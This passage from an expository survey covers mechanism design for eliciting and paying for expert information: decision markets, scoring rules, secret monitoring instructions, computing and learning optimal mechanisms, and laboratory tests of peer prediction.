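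It is hard to make the experts believe the promise. After two bad reports, a project that goes ahead loses 98 on average, and the principal also expects to pay 450 in prizes, so the principal would quietly cancel the test if possible. Gromb and Martimort find that if the principal can make side deals with the experts, the best fraction to test is zero.

### Options that nobody tries

The same problem arises when the principal chooses among several options and sees only what happens under the chosen one. In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run a prediction market on each option and cancel the markets for the options not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how an agent can profit from lying in such a market.

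Suppose a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher forecast chance of a profit.

| | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Current forecast of a profit | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| What the last agent believes | 1/3 | 2/5 |

The company scores forecasts with a quadratic rule and pays each agent for improving on the previous forecast. In this version, moving a forecast from p to an honest belief q earns 2(q − p)² on average. If the agent honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses wind, and the agent earns zero because it has added nothing to the wind forecast. If the agent also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, which the agent knows is the worse option, and the agent expects to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

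Othman and Sandholm had pointed out a related problem in 2010. A single expert paid for accuracy prefers options that are easy to predict. Under the quadratic rule with a cap of 5, an honest forecast earns 3.75 on average if the chosen option has even odds of success, and 5 if it is certain to fail. The expert therefore earns more by steering the principal toward the option that is certain to fail.

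Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, remove the reason to lie by having the principal take every option with some probability and divide the score by the probability of the option taken. Payments for an option taken 1% of the time are therefore 100 times as large, so each forecast counts in expectation as if the principal were certain to test it. The 2014 paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be graded.

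Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. An honest agent now expects 0.01 × 100 × 2/9 = 2/9 from the solar forecast. An agent who lies about wind expects the same 2/9 from solar but expects to lose 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 on the wind forecast, for an overall expected loss of about 0.10.

Every option must have some chance of being tried. If two agents disagree only about an option that the company will never take, any given report earns both of them the same expected payment. The same report is therefore best for both, although it can't be honest for both.

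If a profit is worth 100 to the company, the 1% chance of taking the worse option costs it only 0.07 on average, but the payments are a bigger problem. If solar is the unlikely option and the company takes it, the honest agent gains or loses 66.67. An agent with limited liability can't pay that, and a risk-averse one would want compensation for the gamble. The principal's largest payment also grows without limit as the probability of an option approaches zero. A company that can afford to pay at most 50 would have to take solar at least 1.3% of the time. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that transfers this risk from the market's creator to a third party.

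The more basic objection is about credibility. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". Their 2014 paper relaxes the requirement a little by letting the principal read the final forecasts before setting the probabilities, as long as the agents believe that every option will have some chance of being chosen. Agents may believe this about two similar investments, but it is much harder to believe that a company would risk an option that everyone expects to bankrupt it.

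### A share in the result

The principal can avoid random choices by asking for less information. Chen and colleagues suggest asking one expert to recommend an option and paying the expert a percentage of the resulting profit. The expert then wants the most profitable option, and the principal can credibly promise to always follow the advice because the principal wants to follow it.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that the principal can also reward an honest estimate of how much the recommended option is worth on average, but no other detail of the forecast. A reward for predicting the option's risk, for instance, would give the expert a reason to recommend whichever option is easiest to predict.

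Every suitable payment rule provably amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a company gives an expert a small stake, then offers ten more stakes of 0.1% each. It prices the first as if the project were worth 10, the next as if it were worth 20, and so on up to 100. An expert who expects the best option to earn 65 buys six stakes. The company learns from the purchase that the expert expects the best option to earn between 60 and 70, and the stakes give the expert a reason to recommend that option.

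Oesterheld and Conitzer take the expert's beliefs as given, but shares can also pay for research. In the running example, a right decision is worth 100 whether it is to buy or to stay out. A 5% share therefore pays 5 for a right decision, making it the same as the contract that gets the target effort from one analyst.

Shares work less well with several analysts. Like group pay for a committee, they reward everyone equally for the group's decision, so each analyst is tempted to leave the research to the others.

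Oesterheld and Conitzer find two other limits when the experts' information could point to any option. First, no expert can be allowed to profit when the project does badly, since that expert would gain by recommending a bad option. Second, the principal can't pay experts for how much their reports change the decision, the way a prediction market pays traders for changing the forecast. An expert whose report doesn't affect the decision may still earn as much as one whose report reverses it. The most the principal can do is set larger stakes in advance for experts whose information seems likely to be more valuable.

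These limits don't apply to an expert who can't influence the choice. If one expert knows for certain which option is best, and the principal will follow that advice whatever anyone else reports, the principal can pay a second expert for an accurate forecast of how that option will turn out. The second expert might prefer an option that is easier to predict, but can't change which option is chosen.

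### Scoring agents against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition between agents to let the principal always take the best option. Each agent receives their own score minus the average score of the others. An option that is easy to predict raises everyone's score equally, so no agent gains by steering the principal toward it.

Suppose two agents both believe that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, and the company uses the more optimistic forecast for each option. If both agents are honest, the company chooses wind and each agent earns zero. If one claims that wind has no chance, the company still chooses wind because of the other agent's forecast, and the liar loses 0.32 on average to the honest agent. Hudson proves that the principal gets the best option in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and agents alike, only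 those whose scores sum to zero can guarantee this.

The proof assumes that all the agents know the same things. Agents who do separate research usually know different things, which is the main reason to hire more than one. Since the scores sum to zero, the principal would also have to pay the agents a fee to cover the cost of the research.

To test what happens when forecasts differ, Hudson trained neural networks to advise a simulated decision maker with eight options. Networks trained only for accuracy learned to steer the choice toward predictable options, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained against a second, slightly different forecast did not, and the results kept improving. This is encouraging, but both forecasts came from the same network, whereas two analysts may have studied different documents.

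Even honest forecasts can leave out important outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) considers a principal who must choose between keeping old software and installing an update, and who wants an expert to decide which outcomes are worth predicting. If the expert leaves out a relevant outcome of the option the principal rejects, the principal never sees the result that would reveal the omission.

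### Agents who want a particular decision

Suppose the state always becomes known, but the analyst owns shares in the company and gains 4 if the manager buys. Under the contract that pays 5 for a correct report, an analyst who has seen "down" expects 3.75 from reporting it. Reporting "up" earns 1.25 on average from the contract, but it also leads the manager to buy, so the analyst expects 5.25 in total.

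The manager can remove this temptation by paying the analyst an extra 4 after every decision to stay out. The analyst then gains 4 whatever the manager does, so the original contract works as before. Boutilier develops such payments in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), for cases where the decision doesn't affect the event the expert predicts.

The manager stays out half the time, so the compensation costs 2 on average and raises the expected payment from 3.75 to 5.75. The compensation also makes staying out slightly less attractive to the manager, who now prefers to buy whenever the probability of a rise is above 48%. This doesn't matter when the posterior is 1/4 or 3/4, but it could change a close decision. The manager must also know how large the analyst's interest is, because an analyst who exaggerates it will collect too much and will then prefer that the manager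 stay out.

A principal who cares about the agents' interests as well as its own can charge each agent for the decision's effect on the others. Suppose a company is deciding whether to move to a new office. The sales department is equally likely to gain 10 or nothing from the move, and can pay 1 to find out which. The engineers would gain 4 from staying. If sales must pay 4 whenever the company moves, it asks for the move only when its own gain exceeds the engineers' loss.

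The charge also gives sales the right incentive to do the research. Without research, sales expects to gain 5 from the move, so the company moves and sales nets 1 after the charge. With research, sales asks for the move only if it will gain 10, so it nets (10 − 4)/2 − 1 = 2 on average. The research therefore raises sales' payoff by 1. It also raises the total for both departments by 1, from 5 to 6. The company's decisions are no worse, and if it cares about both departments equally, it has no reason to break its promise.

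This doesn't work when an agent's research reveals how the decision will affect someone else. Suppose sales is sure to gain 4 from moving, while the engineers will gain or lose 10, and only sales can find out which. Sales will report bad news only if the company charges it at least 4 for the move, and good news only if the charge is at most 4, so the charge must be exactly 4. Sales is then willing to be honest, but it has no reason to spend 1 on research that would add 3 to the expected total.

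Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) found that charges like these produce both efficient decisions and efficient research when each agent's information concerns only their own payoff, but that the two aims generally conflict when it also concerns the payoffs of others. Making an agent indifferent to the decision keeps them honest but gives them no reason to put in effort. To reward effort, the principal must base the payment on something else, such as the observed state or another agent's report.

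### Decisions and jobs in place of money

Sometimes the principal can't pay for information. *Online Mechanism Design for Information Acquisition* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and Gatti, 2023) studies agents who receive free signals and care about the decision. The principal commits to a rule that gives the probability of each action for every combination of reports, and chooses the best rule under which the agents report honestly.

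The cost of doing without money can be large. Suppose two analysts have free signals of accuracy 3/4, the odds are even, and both analysts always want the manager to buy. If the manager simply followed the reports, both would always write "up". The best rule that keeps them honest is:

| Reports | Probability that the manager buys |
|---|---|
| Both "up" | 100% |
| One of each | 0% |
| Both "down" | 60% |

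An analyst who has seen "down" expects the colleague to report "down" with probability 5/8. An honest report therefore leads the manager to buy with probability 5/8 × 0.6 = 3/8. A false "up" leads the manager to buy only if the colleague reports "up", which also has probability 3/8, so the analyst has no reason to lie.

The manager expects 60 under this rule, compared with 75 from using honest reports freely and 50 from deciding without any. Keeping the analysts honest therefore loses the manager 15 of the 25 that the information is worth. The analysts also have reason to doubt that the manager will follow the rule, because after two "down" reports it usually requires buying even though the chance of a rise is only 1 in 10. If the manager could pay the analysts, and buying were worth 4 to each of them, compensating both for decisions to stay out would cost at most 4 on average.

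This rule wouldn't give analysts a reason to do research either. The manager buys half the time whether an analyst reports honestly or always writes "up" without looking at the signal, so the analyst would skip the signal if it cost anything.

Doing without money is easier when everyone wants the right decision, because the agents then have no reason to lie and the principal only has to stop them from leaving the work to others. Gershkov and Szentes's scheme does this by asking members in a secret order. According to Shen, the best version that always follows the evidence uses a function that decreases with the number of members already asked. Gerardi and Yariv's committees, by contrast, sometimes commit to deciding against the evidence, a commitment they would be tempted to reconsider once the reports were in.

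Instead of paying for each report, a principal can also offer the prospect of a job. In Shen's model, the principal hires one of the advisers who recommended the action it takes. Suppose two advisers are each right 75% of the time and the principal's own information is right 70% of the time. If the advisers agree, the principal follows them and hires one at random. If they disagree, the principal takes the action its own information favors and hires the adviser who recommended it.

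An honest adviser has a 50% chance of being hired, compared with 40% for one who recommends the opposite of their signal. The lie is less likely to prevail, but when it does, the adviser is more likely to be the only candidate. Shen calls these the majority effect and the minority effect. Here the majority effect is stronger, so the adviser is better off being honest.

An adviser who guesses without doing any research has a 45% chance of being hired. Research raises this by only five percentage points, so the job must be worth at least 12.50 to justify a research cost of 0.625. The principal's decision is no worse under this scheme, and the promise of a job is easy to believe because the principal needs someone to carry out the chosen action and hires a person who recommended it.

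## Computing the best mechanism, and learning it when costs are unknown

The contracts described so far come from formulas for particular cases, such as two states and signals that are equally accurate in both. A manager whose analysts have other costs or signals needs a way to compute the best scheme. Cacciamani and colleagues give a method that works for any finite lists of states, signals and effort levels, as long as the true state is revealed before the agents are paid. They also adapt it for a principal who hires the same agents many times and at first doesn't know what their effort costs or how accurate their signals are.

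### The general mechanism

Their mechanism has three parts:

1. **Instructions.** The principal draws a list of effort levels, one for each agent, from an announced probability distribution. Each agent learns only their own.
2. **Payments.** Each payment can depend on all the instructions, all the reports and the state. It must lie between zero and a cap, M.
3. **A decision rule.** This gives the probability of each action for every combination of instructions and reports.

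Separate payments are a special case of this. The best mechanism is the incentive-compatible one that gives the principal the highest expected payoff after payments. Since the agents in this model don't care about the decision, the decision rule picks the best action given the reports.

### What secret instructions can add

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows why a principal might want to give secret instructions. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night whether the cash in the till matches the bills. Neither a flat wage nor a bonus for finding a mismatch would give him a reason to look. So Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights, and pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Airport security agencies do something similar when they smuggle fake weapons past their own inspectors.

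In a second example, Friday works and Robinson checks on him. Working and checking each cost 1. If Robinson doesn't check, he can only guess whether Friday worked. If Friday always worked, Robinson would know the answer in advance and have no reason to check. Friday would then have no reason to work. The principal therefore secretly tells Friday to rest on a few days, and asks Robinson to check on a few independently chosen days. Robinson earns a payment if his report matches Friday's instruction, and Friday earns one if Robinson confirms that he worked as instructed.

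The table shows what this costs per day when the chance of a check equals the chance that Friday is told to rest.

| Chance of each | Friday's pay for confirmed work | Robinson's pay for confirming work | Robinson's pay for confirming rest | Total expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 | 10 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.001 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

As checks become rarer, Friday works almost every day and the total cost approaches 1, his cost of working, but the largest payments grow without limit. Rahman also points out that the scheme is vulnerable to collusion, because Friday could tell Robinson what his instruction was and save them both the effort.

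The monitor might also find an easier way to do the job. If the easier method would produce different reports in some situation, the principal can deter it with payments of this kind. Otherwise, it catches shirking workers just as well, so the principal can ask for it instead. Rahman uses this argument to show that the principal doesn't need an endless chain of monitors watching other monitors.

Secret instructions can also save money on analysts who rely on the same source. Suppose two analysts can each read the same earnings statement at a cost of 0.625. The statement gives the right indication two times in three, and an analyst who hasn't read it can only guess. A second reading doesn't improve the decision, but it lets the manager check the first. No payment can exceed 12.50.

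| Scheme | Largest payment | Total expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst reads it and is paid for being right | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| Both always read it and are paid for matching | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| One always reads it, and the manager secretly asks the other to read it one time in ten | 12.50 | 1.38 |
| The manager secretly asks one analyst, chosen at random, and asks both one time in 19 | 12.50 | 1.32 |

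In the last scheme, an analyst who is asked to read the statement thinks there is a 10% chance that the colleague is reading it too. If both were asked and their reports match, each earns 12.50. This is the cheapest scheme under the cap. Without a cap there would be no cheapest scheme, because the manager could always save a little more by checking less often and paying more.

### Turning the problem into a linear program

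A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Standard software solves very large linear programs quickly. The mechanism problem isn't linear as it stands, because computing the expected payment means multiplying the unknown probability of a set of instructions by the unknown payment attached to it. It also has far too many constraints. Cacciamani and colleagues deal with both difficulties in three steps.

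**Each product becomes a single unknown.** In the cheapest scheme above, the manager asks both analysts with probability 1/19 and then pays each of them 12.50 for a match. The program has one unknown for the product of these two numbers, 0.658, instead of a separate unknown for each. Similarly, the decision rule has one unknown for the probability that the manager gives particular instructions and then takes a particular action. Expected payments and payoffs are then weighted sums of the unknowns.

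**Shorten the list of deviations.** An agent's plan specifies an effort for every instruction, and a report for every combination of instruction and signal. With k effort levels and l signals, this gives k^k × l^(kl) possible plans. But an agent can choose the best report for each signal separately, so the program doesn't have to list whole plans. For each instruction b, alternative effort b′ and signal s, it includes an unknown z(b, b′, s) that must be at least as large as the expected pay from every possible report. For each b and b′, it then requires

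sum over s of [honest pay(b, s) − z(b, b′, s)] ≥ probability of b × [c(b) − c(b′)]

The pay terms here already include the probabilities of the instruction and the signal. The inequality means that an agent who obeys and reports honestly must earn enough more than a disobedient agent to cover any extra effort, even if the disobedient agent chooses the most profitable lie after every signal.

| Effort levels and signals | Possible plans per agent | Inequalities per agent |
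|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 64 | 20 |
| 3 of each | 531,441 | 90 |
| 5 of each | about 9 × 10²⁰ | 650 |

Dividing each product by the probability of its instructions recovers the mechanism's payment, for example 0.658 ÷ (1/19) = 12.50. This works only if the program rules out impossible products, such as a positive expected payment for instructions that the principal never gives. The program therefore limits each payment product to M times the probability of its instructions and requires the action probabilities to add up correctly. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that the recovered mechanism is the best one. Every incentive-compatible mechanism corresponds to a solution of the program with the same payoff, so a better mechanism would require a solution better than the program's best.

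The same approach works if the manager never learns the true state. They only have to add equations that make each payment the same in every state.

But the program's constraints cover only one agent's deviations at a time, so they don't rule out a no-effort equilibrium. In the earnings-statement example, if the analysts always wrote "up", each would earn 1.25 per request, compared with 0.625 from honest work after the cost of reading.

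### What "polynomial time" leaves out

Cacciamani and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of agents, the best mechanism can be computed in polynomial time, meaning the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of effort levels, signals and states. The program needs a separate payment for every combination of instructions and reports, and each additional agent multiplies the number of combinations.

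| Agents, each with two effort levels and two signals | Payments to compute, with two states |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 10,240 |
| 10 | about 21 million |
| 20 | about 44 trillion |

Even the table of probabilities for each combination of signals grows in the same way, so no method that starts from the full table can avoid this growth.

The problem is much smaller if the signals are conditionally independent, because separate payments are enough. The manager can find the cheapest payments for each agent and effort level with a small program, which has only four payments in this example. But the manager still has to choose which agents to ask, and with 20 different agents there are about a million combinations. If the agents are identical, only the number who work matters, which leaves 21 cases.

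### Learning from repeated hiring

To use the linear program, the manager needs to know the analysts' costs and how accurate their signals are. A manager who has never worked with these analysts won't know either, but may be able to learn both by hiring them repeatedly.

The principal loses some payoff while learning because it has to try mechanisms that turn out to be poor. Regret measures this loss as the total payoff from using the best mechanism in every round, minus the principal's expected total payoff from the mechanisms it actually uses. With the method of Cacciamani and colleagues, regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3). The average loss per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

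A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the manager experiments for N of the T rounds and loses about 1 in each. The resulting estimates are off by about 1/√N, so the manager loses about that much in each later round. The total loss is then about N + T/√N. With a million rounds, the manager loses about 100,000 by experimenting for 100 rounds and about 252,000 by experimenting for 250,000 rounds, but about 20,000 by experimenting for 10,000 rounds, which is T^(2/3).

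#### Estimating the signals

The method assumes that the principal already knows, for each agent and effort level, a possibly expensive scoring rule that makes the agent choose that effort and report honestly. The principal uses these rules to induce each combination of efforts for at least T^(2/3) rounds, and records how often each set of reports occurs with each state.

Estimating one probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 185 rounds by a standard bound, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 18,400. The principal continues until the estimates are precise enough to show that different signals lead to different beliefs. It needs this difference to later reward honest reports strictly more than false ones.

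#### Finding the costs

The principal can't observe the cost of effort but can learn it by changing the pay and seeing when the agent stops working. Suppose the analyst's research is all or nothing and has an accuracy of 3/4. The manager doesn't know that the research costs 0.625, but knows that the analyst will work for a payment of 6 per correct report and won't work for nothing. The manager first tries a payment of 3, then keeps halving the range that contains the lowest payment for which the analyst will work.

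| Pay for a correct report | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 2.44 | 2.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the analyst work? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

After six rounds, the manager knows that the switch happens between 2.44 and 2.53. At the switching point, the extra pay from working equals its cost. The manager then uses each payment for many rounds and averages what the analyst earns. The analyst earns about 1.90 when working at 2.53 and 1.22 when idle at 2.44, so the estimated cost of working is the difference, 0.68. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is off by at most 0.09, the gap between the two payments. Ten more halvings would reduce the gap to less than 0.0001.

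With more than two effort levels, the analyst may respond to a midpoint by choosing a third level. The manager then splits the search in two, finds the cost difference on each side of that level, and adds the two to get the total cost difference. Cacciamani and colleagues show that the number of splits is limited, because an agent's best plan changes only a limited number of times along the line between two scoring rules.

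The agents may lie during this search without affecting the result, because the manager needs only their effort choices and what they were paid. The search uses separate payments, so each agent's choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

#### Committing to a safe mixture

The principal next puts the estimates into the linear program and loosens the constraints slightly, so that errors in the estimates don't rule out the true best mechanism. But the solution is then likely to give the agents slightly weaker incentives than they need.

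Setting the payment even slightly too low can cost the manager a lot. In the all-or-nothing example, the lowest payment for a correct report that induces work is 2.50, which leaves the analyst indifferent between working and guessing. If the manager estimates the analyst's cost at 0.62 instead of 0.625, the computed payment is 2.48. The analyst then stops working, and the manager's expected payoff from the decision falls from 75 to 50.

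The manager can fix this by mixing the computed scheme with a more generous one. If the manager gives 99% weight to the payment of 2.48 and 1% to the known payment of 6, a correct report earns 2.515. The analyst then works, and the expected payment is only about 0.01 above the minimum.

In the general version, the principal mixes the computed payments with two others. The first is the known scoring rule for the requested effort, which makes that effort strictly better than any other. This rule may leave an agent indifferent between an honest report and a false one, so the second is a quadratic rule, built from the estimated beliefs, that makes honesty strictly better. As the estimates improve, the principal puts almost all the weight on the computed payments. The principal uses joint payments only at this stage, once honest work is an equilibrium.

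### How large the bound is

The T^(2/3) result describes how regret grows, but the constants in front of it are very large. For two agents with two effort levels and two signals each, and two states, the bound that Cacciamani and colleagues prove is approximately

3.2 million × M³ ÷ (ρℓ) × (a logarithmic term) × T^(2/3)

Here a right decision is worth at most 1. ρ is the margin by which the known scoring rules favor the requested effort. ℓ is the distance between the beliefs that different signals produce, measured as the sum of the squared differences in each state's probability. The bound is looser when the margin is small or the signals are hard to tell apart.

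With M = 1, the principal can't lose more than 3 per round under any scheme. Even if ρ is 1 and ℓ is 2, the largest values the model allows, the bound falls below 3 per round only after about 10²⁰ rounds. The method may work in fewer rounds, since the proof uses generous approximations at nearly every step. But the bound gives no useful guarantee to a manager who hires analysts a few hundred times.

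### What the method assumes

It is a strong assumption that the principal knows suitable scoring rules without knowing the agents' costs. A large enough payment will usually induce the most effort, but an intermediate level is harder to induce. Suppose the analyst can choose an accuracy of 1/2, 3/4 or 1, at costs of 0, 0.625 and 2.5. The analyst chooses 3/4 only if a correct report pays between 2.50 and 7.50, so the manager must already know a payment in that range.

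The method also requires the principal to see, after each round, how hard every agent worked. Cacciamani and colleagues suggest that the principal can infer this from honest reports. But distinguishing an accuracy of 3/4 from guessing takes many reports, and the search for costs relies on seeing the effort after a single round, when the reports may not be honest.

*Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) uses examples from market research to defend the assumption that the principal can see effort. A firm could require an expert to host an online survey on the firm's website, or could place trusted employees among the interviewers. But if a contract could base payment on what the firm sees, a flat fee for the observed work would be enough. The model therefore fits cases in which the principal can see effort but can't prove it well enough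 to base payments on it.

The running example also breaks the condition that different signals must lead to different beliefs at every effort level, which requires ℓ to be greater than zero. An analyst who does no work sees a coin toss, and both results leave the odds even. If the manager tried to estimate these signals, the first stage might never end.

Finally, the agents must respond to each round's payments without thinking about later rounds. In the all-or-nothing example, an analyst could refuse to work for less than 5 during the search. The manager would conclude that the research costs 1.25 and keep paying about 5 for a correct report. The analyst would then net 3.125 in each later round instead of 1.25, after giving up a little income at the start. Hiring different analysts with similar costs would reduce this temptation, because those who refused work at the start wouldn't benefit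 later.

### Learning with a single agent

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, had already obtained a T^(2/3) bound for one agent. They treat the problem like a bandit problem, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each effort level is a machine, and its payout is the most the principal can earn while inducing that effort. Unlike the player, the principal can't choose directly and has to offer a scoring rule that makes the agent choose that effort level.

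The principal keeps learning throughout, rather than testing everything first and then committing. In each round, it calculates the highest payoff that each effort level could have given the data so far, and induces the level for which this payoff is highest. If a level looks good only because data are limited, trying it provides more data, and its calculated payoff soon falls. As in the method for several agents, the principal adjusts the payments so that the agent chooses the intended effort.

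Unlike the bound for several agents, Chen and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on the number of states. Their model also lets the agent's research change the state, as when an analyst's published report moves a stock's price.

A principal may care more about finding a good rule by the end of a trial period than about losses during it. For this problem, Wang and colleagues' method needs about CK²/ε² rounds to come within ε of the best payoff, where K is the number of effort levels and C is the number of possible observations. Chen and colleagues' earlier method needs about C³K⁶/ε³. When K and C are both 2 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 800 and 512,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. Wang and colleagues' method needs even fewer rounds when one effort level is clearly better than the others.

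More recent work on ordinary contracts drops the assumption that the principal sees effort. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study a principal who sees only the outcome of the work and an agent who has two possible actions and a private cost per unit of effort. The best achievable regret over T rounds grows like √T if this cost never changes, and like T^(2/3) if the cost can change from round to round in the least favorable way. Over a million rounds, these rates correspond to 1,000 and 10,000, again before constants. This suggests that learning can be fast even when effort is hidden, at least in simple cases. But the agent in this model doesn't report information, so the principal never has to reward honesty.

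*Learning to Lead* (2025) reaches nearly √T in a broader model, where the agent acts strategically and the principal sees neither the agent's actions nor preferences. It leaves open the case of several agents, noting that competition and cooperation among them could change what the principal can learn.

A principal who hires only once can't learn the cost from experience, but may not need to know it. In Liu and Saona's model, only the agent knows what the research costs, so the principal uses the rule with the strongest incentive under a cap, which works for the widest range of costs. However, the principal can overpay. In the all-or-nothing example, a manager who pays 5 for a correct report spends 3.75 on average, but one who knew the cost could have spent 1.875.

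### When the principal knows almost nothing

Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, consider a principal who knows even less and never observes the truth. The principal is a researcher who wants to know how much people will value a new product once they are familiar with it. People can find out their own value, but at a cost. The researcher doesn't know how values are distributed, how they are related across people, or what else people could learn, but can recruit any number of people and spend any amount of money.

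Even so, Camara and colleagues prove that no scheme can reveal a feature of the distribution in every equilibrium unless that feature is always the same. They then set a weaker standard, which requires the scheme to reveal the feature in at least one equilibrium and never leave the researcher with a worse estimate than if nobody had learned anything. Under this standard, a scheme can reveal only the average value or a rescaled version of it.

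Suppose the product is worth 30 to half the population and 10 to the other half, and nobody yet knows which group they belong to. Everyone is willing to pay 20, which is the correct average because individual errors cancel out. But the errors don't cancel out when the researcher counts how many people would buy at a given price. At a price of 25, nobody says they would buy, although half of them would after trying the product.

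Errors that people share don't cancel. If the product may have a flaw that would lower its value to everyone, and nobody checks for it, the average will be wrong too. The proposed remedy has two stages:

1. Each person predicts the average answer to a survey, and a proper scoring rule pays them for accuracy.
2. Each person then states the most they would pay for the product. The researcher draws a random price, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than the amount they stated.

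Because the price is random, people do best by answering honestly in the second stage, where their answer determines whether they buy but not what they pay. The bets in the first stage encourage people to look for anything that affects everyone's answers. If others are checking for the flaw, someone who doesn't check will make a worse prediction. When the stakes are high enough, people keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated, and these errors average out in a large sample.

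There may also be an equilibrium in which nobody checks. The survey answers then don't depend on the flaw, so checking wouldn't improve anyone's prediction. The researcher learns nothing new but isn't misled.

Unlike in peer prediction, the researcher in this scheme has a product to sell, which gives people a reason to answer honestly apart from the bets. Camara and colleagues also apply the scheme to voting. Committee members bet on the margin of a vote before casting their own, so they have a reason to study the options. In the best equilibrium, a large committee nearly always makes the right choice, and in any equilibrium it does at least as well as someone who chooses without consulting anyone.

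## What happened when people were paid this way

Theory alone can't settle whether people paid for agreement will work honestly or agree blindly. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for paying people whose answers nobody can check in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, and finds the evidence for them sparse and generally weak. Many of the experiments also hand participants their information, so they test whether people report honestly but not whether they make the effort to gather it.

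### Blind agreement in the laboratory

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), ran the first controlled test of peer prediction. They recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them a story about children collecting candy from one of two equally likely houses. One house gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%; otherwise, both give gummy bears. Each player privately receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check the claims, and pays each player according to what everyone claimed.

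In the peer prediction versions, the same three or four players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. Each earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average pay per round. In all, 1,988 workers played 861 games.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other player, with most pay for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
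| Match one other player, with equal pay for both candies | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Four players, with a gain for breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| Four players, with little pay for a unanimous claim | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| Fixed pay of $0.90, playing alone | $0.90 | – | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

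Under the first two rules, people found the profitable no-effort equilibrium, as theory suggests they might, and at most about 5% of games settled on honest reporting. The second rule also tests whether telling the truth is the easiest way to coordinate when neither answer stands out. Both candies paid the same, but a gummy bear came up 55% of the time. Players noticed this small difference and said in the exit survey that they used it to coordinate.

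The third and fourth rules are meant to make blind agreement unstable or unprofitable, like the third message Azrieli proposes. They did stop blind agreement, which appeared in fewer than 5% of games under either rule, but honesty didn't replace it. Under the third rule, more than half of the players made nearly random claims. Under the fourth, players mixed true and false claims and earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they would have earned if everyone had been honest. This doesn't contradict the theory, which compares honesty only with other equilibria, because these players hadn't settled on one.

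The success of fixed pay is weak evidence about how to pay analysts. The players already had the candy, so telling the truth was easiest, whereas an analyst on a fixed fee can skip the research and still be paid. The players could also coordinate easily because they stayed in the same groups and saw the history. Gao and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with new partners in every round, and with tasks where honesty takes much more work than strategic play.

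Lehmann describes one later trial under peer prediction, but it doesn't fill this gap. Mandal and colleagues (2020) paid Mechanical Turk workers for forecasts under four variants, one of which drew on Correlated Agreement, the multi-question method. They compared the workers' answers with averages from a forecasting tournament whose members were paid for being right, so the workers weren't really playing against one another. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than random guessing.

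### Paying people to find something out

The clearest evidence on effort comes from *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025). In the study, 210 students recruited through the website Prolific saw ten pairs of boxes filled with yellow and blue balls. In each pair, one box, chosen with even odds, was the "actual" box. The students knew roughly how the colors were divided and had to pick a box. Before picking, they could see one ball drawn from the actual box if they counted the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros.

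The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could compare three ways of paying:

- **A flat fee.** Students received £3.25 whatever they picked.
- **Pay for accuracy.** They gained £0.20 for each correct pick and lost £0.20 for each wrong one, on top of the £3.25.
- **Peer bets.** They gained or lost according to how popular their pick was, compared with how popular it should have been beforehand. If 60% of students could be expected to pick a box and 82% did, each of them gained 22 pence.

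A bet pays off when its side turns out more popular than expected, so a student with an unusual signal has no reason to hide it. In the running example, suppose a large group of analysts works at the target effort, and the manager pays each one 10 × (the share who wrote the same report − 1/2). A correct report then earns 2.50 and a wrong one loses 2.50, the usual difference of 5. If everyone writes "up", the rule cancels all the bets and nobody earns anything.

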